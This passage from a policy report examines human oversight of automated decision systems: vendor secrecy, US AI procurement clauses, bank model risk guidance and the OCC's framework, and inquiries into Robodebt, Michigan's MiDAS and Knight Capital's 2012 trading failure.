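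Both arguments are stronger for the code and the scoring weights than for the error rate. A competitor can't rebuild a model from the fact that 5 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, and that figure is of little use to a dishonest claimant. Publishing it might lose the supplier a sale, but only because it would give buyers information they needed.

For the parts that do deserve protection, an agency can limit who sees them:

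- **Confidential audit:** an examiner inspects the system under a duty of secrecy and reports the findings. The agency should choose the examiner, because one whom the supplier chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.
- **Escrow:** a third party holds the code and documents and releases them if, say, the supplier goes bankrupt. This protects the agency's exit but doesn't help with daily checks unless the contract also allows inspection.
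- **Disclosure to a regulator:** Bunnell (2021) proposes an independent Algorithmic Transparency Commission for a state or city. It could build up expertise that a small agency lacks, though Bunnell recognises that the industry might capture it.

None of these gives a claimant the reasons for the decision in her case, and courts have had to weigh disclosing those reasons against secrecy separately. Agencies can also use their spending power to get more openness from suppliers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* suggests that agencies count openness alongside price when they compare bids, or make data-sharing a condition of the contract. This works best where several suppliers compete and the agency can manage without one of them.

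### American federal contract rules

The US government has more buying power than any city, and two sets of rules now govern how its agencies use it. Memorandum M-25-22, the companion to M-25-21, covers AI purchases in general. The law firm Wiley summarised it in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, issued a narrower contract clause in September 2026.

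| | M-25-22 | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI systems, except AI embedded in common commercial products | Products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| In effect | Contracts awarded or renewed after 1 October 2025 | New GSA solicitations from 19 October 2026 |
| Who must act | The agency, when it plans and writes the contract | Mainly the contractor |
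| Testing | Before award, with continuing rights to test and monitor | Government may run automated assessments and suspend use at any time |

GSA's first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all purchases of "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The final version covers only language models, so it excludes conventional models that score benefit claims or loans.

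Within that scope, the clause gives agencies several of the rights that the cities lacked. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause overrides the contractor's commercial terms, so the contractor can't use them to take those rights away. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the system must offer "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability. If the system works through intermediate steps, such as searching for documents, it must also provide a summary of the steps it records. The summary would help a caseworker see which documents the system retrieved, but the clause doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

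The audit trail covers the software's actions, so an agency that wants an override rate has to log its caseworkers' decisions too. It should probably copy the trail as it goes, since Mondaq notes that the final clause excludes logs and metadata from "Data Outputs", one of the two kinds of data that count as the government's.

A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model's outputs significantly more biased or less accurate, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. If the notice came a week after the change, a caseworker with 240 files a day would have handled 1,200 with the worse model over five working days. The contractor often builds its product on another company's model and, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out, relies on that company to tell it about changes, so it may not know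 sooner. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) reported that the March draft also covered simultaneous access to the old and new models. That would let an agency run the same claims through both and compare the errors.

Neither set of rules fully covers AI built into other software. M-25-22 excludes common products with embedded AI, such as word processors. The GSA clause covers AI-enabled document tools, but not products in which the language model is "incidental or ancillary". A supplier that adds an assistant to software an agency already owns could argue that the assistant is incidental.

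In Europe, an agency has to obtain instructions and accuracy figures through its contract until the AI Act's postponed duties on suppliers take effect.

### Officials' accounts of their work

Interviews can uncover practices that contracts and inventories don't record. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who work on or with AI in the British public sector, many of them in services for children with special educational needs. Interviewees described council staff secretly pasting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT. An official survey would probably miss this, since staff have reason to deny it.

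The participants also described councils as "at the mercy of vendors", who left requests for changes unanswered for long periods. Staff had little training, and one called her council's AI policy long-winded, full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Councils rarely discussed error rates, appeals or how much work staff had to redo. Several people saw a mismatch between those formally responsible for oversight and those with the power or skill to act.

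One participant said a social worker had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary described something completely different. If she had not read it, the participant said, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan. Nobody knows how many inaccurate summaries other staff accepted without reading them.

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six agencies. In their agencies, data-protection and security staff examined a project when it started or changed and could veto it, but oversight mostly stopped after approval. Few of the agencies had logging or oversight requirements specific to AI, and only one official knew of an AI governance body with formal authority in their organisation. Staff outside the digital units already had heavy workloads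 and saw supervising imperfect software as another burden.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use other software to do so, will make this worse. An agent that takes 20 actions on each of 240 claims a day takes 4,800 actions daily, and an approval given at the start of the project covers none of them individually. The argument is plausible, but the interviews support only the part about existing procedures. The prediction about agents comes from the researchers' reading of other work.

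All these studies found their participants through personal or professional contacts. The German officials had taken an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated. Recruitment for the American city study started from the researchers' networks, and the sample skewed towards large cities. One participant's department was wary of researchers it didn't know. Agencies with no interest in AI oversight, or with something to hide, are probably missing. Conditions in the average agency may be worse than these accounts suggest, although people with complaints may have been keener to talk. The interviews help explain how oversight fails in particular places, but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

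At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas would let agents do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring of the networks. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop.

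Rojas was giving his own view, and he was talking about IT and security rather than decisions on farm loans or food benefits. M-25-21 still requires human review for high-impact uses where appropriate, and his statement isn't evidence that the department has dropped it. But it does show why an agency with no budget for reviewers may fail to carry out a written duty. The safeguards he proposed are also meant for a different kind of error. Network monitoring can detect that an agent opened a file it had no permission to read, but not that it used last year's income to calculate this year's benefit.

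## Supervisory reviews and surveys of financial firms

A bank examiner can ask for test results, logs and contracts that a claimant or a journalist would struggle to get. Examiners can also compare these records with detailed guidance on controlling models, which American regulators first published in 2011 and replaced with a looser version in April 2026.

### From the inventory to limits on use

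The new text is the joint work of the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes good practice throughout a model's life.

Suppose a bank wants a model to predict which loan applicants will default. It starts by writing down what the model is for. It also enters the model in an inventory of the models it is developing or using, with enough detail to judge their risks. The inventory helps the bank notice when several models depend on the same data, since one fault could affect them all.

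The developers test the model on loans they didn't use to build it (an out-of-sample test) and on loans from another period (an out-of-time test). If they built it on loans from 2021 to 2023, they might use loans from 2024 for the out-of-time test. A model can pass the out-of-sample test and fail the out-of-time test because it may have learned patterns that held only from 2021 to 2023.

A bank normally validates a model before using it. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and compare its predictions with real outcomes. Suppose the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 4 per cent, and 600 of them defaulted instead of the expected 400. The validators would ask whether to recalibrate the model or rebuild it. If the need is urgent, a bank can start using a model before validation ends, but it should warn users of the limitations and consider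 restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

Validators also need someone to act on the faults they find. "Effective challenge", as the agencies call it, requires people with the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence in the bank to get it changed.

Once the model is running, the bank monitors whether new products, customers or market conditions have made it less accurate. The bank also limits the model to the purpose it was tested for. Managers who want to use a car-loan model for mortgages should analyse the new use first.

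How much of this a bank does for each model depends on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it and watch for signs that it is becoming material. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, such as losses and errors in financial reports. A model that wrongly refuses a few hundred small loans a year could therefore count as immaterial, although each refusal may matter a great deal to the applicant.

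### The model and the single case

Model risk management oversees the model, and an underwriter's review oversees one application. Each can find errors that the other would miss.

In the example, the model predicted a default rate of 4 per cent, but the actual rate was 6 per cent. An underwriter who approves 50 loans a month would expect two of them to default at the lower rate and three at the higher one. He might not hear about any of these defaults for a year or more, so he has almost no chance of noticing the error. The validators, reviewing 10,000 loans, see 200 more defaults than the model predicted.

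If the model is sound but 50 of 10,000 applications contain a wrong income figure, the validators' averages would barely change. But an underwriter who opens the payslip can correct the figure in a minute.

The guidance covers the underwriter's role only indirectly. It recommends feedback from the people who use a model, and statistical checks on any expert judgement used in the model's design. It does not cover how often reviewers override the model or whether their overrides are right. A bank could follow all of the guidance and still not know how many wrong scores its underwriters accept.

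### The change of 17 April 2026

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm memo, compares the old text with the new one:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only "complex" methods; not simple arithmetic, or rule-based software with no such theory behind it |
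| Size of bank | No general threshold; the FDIC set one of $1 billion in 2017 | Mainly banks with assets above $30 billion |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Validators' independence | Detailed suggestions, such as linking pay to the quality of validation | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Board | Approves policies and reviews them every year | Clear roles and accountability |
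| Generative and agentic AI | Not yet in use | Out of scope |
| Departing from the text | Formally non-binding, but tied to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the revision, attributes it to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The agencies also wanted to reduce unnecessary burden. The law firm Davis Polk notes that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it carried the force of law. That complaint is reasonable, and banks couldn't always tell what they had to do. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that it didn't require them to validate models every year.

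The narrower definition has odd effects on lending. A scorecard whose points came from a statistical analysis of past loans probably still counts as a model, but a manager's rule to refuse anyone with a debt ratio above 45 per cent probably doesn't, even if it excludes many applicants. Rule-based software can also do great damage, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. On the same day, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance, which was written specifically for credit scoring models.

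The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". In a footnote, they leave banks to choose controls for these models under the banks' general risk-management practices. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, took the same position in May, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, but she also asked whether the Fed's AI guidance was "fit for the future".

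The American Bankers Association welcomed the change. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, supports it only in part. It argues that the old text suited statistical models that always give the same answer to the same input, and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful projects. But it criticizes the agencies for removing the text without replacing it. It also argues that the old approach, with a named owner and validator for each model, doesn't cover a chain of AI agents in which one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* reminds banks that they still have to manage the risks. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move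 in the opposite direction from the agencies on agentic AI.

The agencies' reason justifies leaving out detailed tests better than leaving out everything. Nobody yet knows how best to validate a language model that gives a different answer each time. But however the software works, a bank can still record what the system is for, list it in the inventory and give someone the power to get it changed.

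Despite the promise of no criticism, regulators can still act if poor model risk management leads a bank to break the law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. But on 27 August, the OCC and FDIC issued a final rule that defines that phrase and sets standards for "matters requiring attention", the problems that examiners formally tell a bank to fix. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes the result as a higher bar. An examiner who finds that a bank has stopped validating its credit model therefore can't object merely because the bank departed from the guidance, and now has a narrower exception to rely on. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked regulators to scrap the policies that raised the bar, citing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

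European lenders will face binding duties once the AI Act's postponed rules on credit scoring apply. American banks currently have guidance, which they can depart from without penalty.

### The promised request and the OCC's framework

In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. That request had apparently not appeared by the end of November. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request that the FDIC published, but it concerns examinations of banks' computer systems and security.

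On 4 November the OCC, acting alone, issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' everyday use of "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for artificial intelligence. The framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

The framework is more demanding on human review than anything in the April text. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or halt the system's actions, and that clicking a button to approve them isn't necessarily meaningful oversight. The OCC also distinguishes between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who monitors an autonomous system and can intervene.

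The OCC's framework does not bind banks. It mostly describes what they "may" document or "could" consider, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Banks aren't even expected to use the framework to assess themselves, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the framework's example of how to sort uses into four risk tiers. The factors include the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts, and whether the bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for a credit-denial notice. Real-time credit decisions fall in the top tier, "Critical", and AI-assisted underwriting falls in the next, "High".

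That lower tier makes sense only if the underwriter corrects mistakes, and an examiner who assigns the tier from the process chart can't tell whether the underwriter does. The OCC's warning about button-clicking is a reason for the examiner to ask for the override records as well.

Another of the OCC's suggestions, as reported by Mayer Brown, would be easier to check. A bank could state a system's limits in testable terms and treat anything outside them as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. If a customer-service agent may answer questions but not waive fees, an examiner can search the logs for waived fees without having to decide whether any particular customer deserved a waiver.

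### Validating a model the bank can't see

Many banks buy models from companies that won't show them the code, the training data or the method. The 2011 guidance expected a bank to obtain evidence from the supplier about how it developed the model, and to have a contingency plan in case the supplier failed. The 2026 text acknowledges that a bank may not receive everything it would have for its own model. It still recommends that the bank validate the model by learning what it can about the design, data and performance, and by comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes. It doesn't explicitly require a contingency plan.

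A bank can learn a good deal about a supplier's scoring model without seeing how it works inside. It can score old applications whose outcomes it knows and check whether people with low scores defaulted more often. It can change one fact in an application and see how far the score moves, or compare the supplier's score with a simple scorecard built by its own staff. It can also submit the same 1,000 old applications every month. If the model normally gives identical answers to identical inputs, any change in those scores means the supplier has altered something.

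The test on old loans can make a model look better than it is, because the supplier may have trained the model on credit records that already show how the same borrowers' loans turned out. The bank therefore needs to test the model on loans made after the training data ended, so the supplier has to disclose that date. The bank then has to wait for some of those loans to go bad. If that takes two years and the supplier updates the model every six months, the bank will have validated a version that is four updates old.

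Outside tests also reveal little about data that the supplier adds. A bank can change the income on an application to see how the score responds, but it can't do the same with data it never sees. If that data includes a proxy for race, the bank might detect a difference in average scores between groups without being able to find the cause.

The OCC's November framework notes that ordinary validation may not be enough for AI systems that behave differently from one run to the next. It also discusses the contract terms that American cities lacked, including advance notice of changes and the right to test a system, restrict its use or stop using it.

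Whether a bank can get such terms depends on its bargaining power. Independent Banker's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* covers a report in which industry groups describe a "structural dependence" on a small number of suppliers. The groups were arguing for lighter rules, but the dependence is also a reason for supervisors to examine suppliers more closely.

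The three agencies and the regulator of credit unions have also proposed looser guidance on outside suppliers to replace their 2023 version, with comments due by 16 November 2026. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, the regulators found that banks had applied the 2023 guidance too broadly and treated its examples as requirements. Under the proposal, a bank could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or where the bank has few alternatives. This is realistic for a small bank that can't easily replace its main software company, but a bank could also use its dependence on a supplier to justify weak control over it.

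### What examiners ask and what the public learns

Examiners have been asking banks about AI systems throughout 2026. In June, three people familiar with the examinations told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and identity checks (republished by CNA as *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). The regulators also asked about human oversight, suppliers, subcontractors and "kill switches". One of the three people said that AI comes up in every bank examination.

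By October, regulators' questions had turned to AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). They asked whether humans remain involved in key decisions, whether a bank can trace what an agent did, and how it would shut one down. Much of the concern was about cyberattacks and financial stability. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A bank could satisfy a supervisor on all of these points even if its underwriters approved every recommendation without reading it.

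Both stories report the questions but not the answers. The sources in the June story stayed anonymous because the discussions are private, and in October the three American agencies declined to comment. Supervisors keep examination findings confidential partly so that banks will speak openly and partly because news of a weakness could alarm depositors. Secrecy may well improve the examinations, but it also means that applicants, researchers and rival banks can't find out whether examiners looked at human review in lending, how many banks they looked at, or what they found.

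Surveys can fill part of this gap, but they depend on what firms report about themselves. The first American Banker article cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which close to three-quarters of companies planned to use autonomous agents within two years, while only 21 per cent had a "mature" way of governing them. The article doesn't give the number of respondents or explain what counted as mature, and the figures cover companies in general, not financial firms specifically. A compliance manager who answers such a question may also know the bank's policy well without knowing what the underwriting team does in practice.

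What a survey counts can matter as much as whether firms answer honestly. Suppose a bank uses AI in ten ways, and a person reviews the output in nine of them. In the tenth, instant approval of credit cards, software alone makes the decisions. The bank could truthfully report that people review 90 per cent of its AI uses, even if credit card approvals account for 99 per cent of the decisions. Readers of the survey would need the number of decisions for each use, and some evidence that the reviewers in the other nine change anything.

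Even a published count of examiners' findings would now be hard to interpret. If the OCC and FDIC issue fewer matters requiring attention about models after August 2026, banks may have improved, or examiners may have found it harder to meet the new standard for issuing them.

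## Official inquiries into failed systems

Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential. After a serious failure, however, a commission, court or regulator can make an organisation hand over its emails, legal advice and logs, and it often publishes what it learns. Such records exist for Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS system and the 2012 software failure at the trading firm Knight Capital. Unlike an override rate or an inventory, these records can show who received a warning and what that person did about it.

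### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process to look for people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. Recipients reported their income for each fortnight, but the tax office's figure covered the whole year. The software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with each report. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department invited recipients to explain any difference and demanded money back from those who couldn't show that their reports were right.

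Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports no income while she is on benefits. The tax office records her income for the year as A$26,000, and the software spreads this evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 (a rule invented for this example), the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

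The mistake doesn't cancel out over the year. The average is A$1,000 too low for the fortnights when she worked, but she wasn't claiming benefits then, so she gets no credit for it. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady incomes, and many recipients' earnings varied a lot between fortnights.

In the process the commission describes, the department could demand repayment without any official first establishing what the woman had earned in any given fortnight. The annual figure could have been a good reason for an official to ask for payslips, but the process left her to disprove the software's calculation. The scheme covered income as far back as 2010–11, so someone who had thrown away payslips from an old job could end up with the same debt as someone who had cheated.

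Officials had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the Department of Human Services set out the scheme's main features in a minute of June 2014, without identifying the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services asked lawyers about the plan and learned in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". On 25 March 2015, the Cabinet committee that controls spending approved the scheme based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

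Some recipients appealed their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many decisions at the tribunal's first tier rejected averaging, yet the scheme continued. The tribunal could correct the debt under appeal, but someone in the department had to notice that the same reasoning applied to all the others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, recommended a system for bringing such decisions to senior officials and asked the tribunal's successor to publish the important ones.

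The best chance to stop the scheme came in early 2017. After public criticism, the department paused it to fix problems with the rollout, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. According to the Royal Commission, an official from Social Services did not mention the 2014 legal advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff. The Ombudsman later received it with newer advice, which the Royal Commission found was wrong and had been influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. An accompanying explanation falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since 2014. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The independent inquiry made an unlawful scheme more credible because the Ombudsman relied on evidence from the officials under investigation.

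Lawyers inside the departments didn't stop the scheme either. Neilson (2023) reports in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that in September 2017 the Social Services legal team sought advice to justify averaging while others were questioning whether it was lawful. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke social security law. That advice came almost five years after the first.

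The government then cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected. *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), from Australia's financial supervisor, APRA, adds that the government settled a class action in 2020 and that the prime minister apologised that June. Refunds can't repair all of the harm. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

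Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address points where warnings were lost. The Commission recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether the law has to change first, and that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't. It also recommended that officials have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman and that managers respond to feedback from frontline staff. It asked the government to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and to consider creating a body to audit those decisions.

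The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading the other department in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four. It didn't refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal court. The two inquiries had much of the same evidence but reached different conclusions about some of the individuals, partly because they applied different tests. They agreed more on the sequence of events than on what each person intended.

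### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had good reasons to look harder for fraud when the state commissioned MiDAS. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) notes that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years.

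According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software flagged a discrepancy in a claimant's records, sent her a questionnaire, and used a logic tree (a chain of fixed rules) to determine whether she had committed fraud. It could then start to collect the money by taking her tax refund or part of her wages.

The questionnaire was supposed to give claimants a chance to explain, but it didn't tell them why the software had flagged them. One question asked whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. Some claimants never received a questionnaire. Others had stopped claiming years earlier, and the agency sent theirs to online accounts they no longer used. The software treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later appeal ruling.

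Replying on time didn't always help. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes how the agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud in December 2014 and billed him for $19,910. He protested through its website before the deadline. The hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. He sued on 9 September, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings void. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed his deadline because the notices had gone to an account he had stopped checking.

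Appeals gave the agency's managers a warning. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that judges upheld fraud findings in only 8 per cent of appeals. Innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, so this figure doesn't measure the software's error rate. But it was a strong reason to recheck a few findings that nobody had appealed. At the error rate the agency eventually found, a random sample of 20 would have contained about 17 wrong findings.

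The agency stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases that hadn't gone to appeal. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed | Number reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
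| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

News reports often give a figure of 93 per cent instead. That figure comes from the first batch of reviews, in which the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. In most reversed cases, the agency had overpaid the claimant, but she hadn't intended to deceive it. The 85 per cent is therefore the share of fraud accusations that were wrong, and a smaller share of overpayment findings were wrong.

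Some 44 per cent of findings involving an investigator did not hold up on review, compared with 85 per cent of those made without one. The difference may not be due to the investigators, because the software chose which cases to refer to them, and those cases may have been stronger or weaker from the start. The review also covers only cases that ended in a penalty, so it leaves out every flag that an investigator dismissed.

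These gaps make it impossible to say how good the investigators were, because a 44 per cent reversal rate is consistent with both no scrutiny and fairly careful review. If 44 per cent of the flags they received were wrong, they may have corrected none of them. If 85 of every 100 flags were wrong, as in the automated cases, investigators who kept all 15 correct flags would have had to dismiss about 73 of the wrong ones (86 per cent) to end up with the same reversal rate.

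The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported on the first 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. In 72 per cent of the fraud determinations it reversed, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter and concluded that claimants had worked in weeks when they said they hadn't. The same error occurred in Robodebt, over a longer period, and in Michigan it occurred even in cases that staff handled. A quarterly total doesn't show which weeks a claimant worked, so investigators need weekly figures from employers, and the agency noted that employers were often difficult to persuade.

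By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The Michigan Supreme Court also allowed claimants to seek damages, and in January 2024 a lower court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covers about 3,000 people, according to Carr, an average of about $6,700 each before any fees. About 40,000 people had been wrongly accused, but the settlement was only for those the agency had forced to pay without a chance to be heard. By then, some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

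### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's failed software traded shares and made no decisions about individual people, but the case is relevant because the firm had a specific written duty to control the software. Since July 2011, a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had required brokers to maintain risk controls that prevent mistaken orders, and their chief executives to certify every year that the controls complied. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, describes how little effect these requirements had.

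Knight's compliance department listed the controls the firm already had and confirmed that they worked. It didn't consider what would happen if the program that sent orders to the stock exchanges malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the firm's review procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to confirm that controls existed. In March 2012, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that it complied. The SEC accepted that this wording was a drafting error he hadn't noticed.

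In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran the order program. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check, so nobody noticed. That server still held Power Peg, an old function the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of Power Peg that counted the shares it had already traded, without testing whether the rest still worked. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

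At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of staff emails that named the order program and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers worked properly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the market because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. No reviewer could have approved or rejected them one at a time, so the only human intervention that would have helped was to switch the program off.

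Senior staff saw a large position growing in one account soon after the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any system that would block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no automatic alarm, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the program while it was trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began to run Power Peg too.

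Knight lost more than $460 million. Its trades also moved the prices of dozens of shares, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* records that the firm agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant. The SEC blamed the firm for having no second check, although Elish's work on crumple zones might lead one to expect it to blame the technician. It also pointed to a missed opportunity in October 2011, when Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data by mistake. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

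### The causes compared

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on paper | Chance to explain, tribunal, Ombudsman | Questionnaire, right to appeal | Duty to maintain risk controls, yearly certificate |
| Who could have stopped it | Ministers and senior officials | Agency managers | Senior staff and technicians |
| Warnings | Legal advice, tribunal decisions, public criticism | Lost appeals, growing backlog | 97 emails, a large position on screen |
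| Why it continued | Advice did not reach Cabinet, officials misled the Ombudsman | Silence counted as fraud, notices went astray | Nobody read the emails, no stop procedure |
| Time in operation | About four years | 22 months | 45 minutes |
| Main harm | False debts, severe distress | About 44,000 fraud findings later reversed | Loss of more than $460 million |
| Repair | Debts cancelled, refunds, class action | Refunds, $20 million settlement | $12 million penalty, outside consultant |

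Someone had the formal power to stop each system, and each organisation had evidence of the fault while its system was running. The people who had the evidence at Knight didn't recognise it, while some of those in Australia did and kept it from the people who needed it. Clearer alerts might have saved Knight but would have done little to stop Robodebt. The Royal Commission's proposals on legal advice and the Ombudsman are better suited to Robodebt's problem because they make it harder for one official to withhold a warning.

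Both benefits systems also failed for a reason that had little to do with software. They treated a discrepancy as proof unless the claimant disproved it, so a claimant who missed the notice because it went to the wrong address could end up with a debt. The agencies would have avoided many of these errors, even with the same data and flags, if they had required evidence of what the claimant had earned in the period in question.

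### Simple software and machine learning

Most of these systems were simple. Robodebt averaged income by dividing it by 26, MiDAS used fixed rules to make its automated findings, and Knight's order program ran ordinary code. The causes in the table would apply almost unchanged to machine learning, because they concern how people used the output. For example, an agency could replace averaging with an excellent fraud model and still demand repayment from everyone who didn't answer a letter.

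The Dutch childcare benefits affair is closer than Robodebt to how agencies use such models today. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A model that scored applications for risk had helped to select files for staff to check. Unlike in Robodebt, officials in such a system may take a file's selection as a sign of guilt, especially if they don't know why the model picked it.

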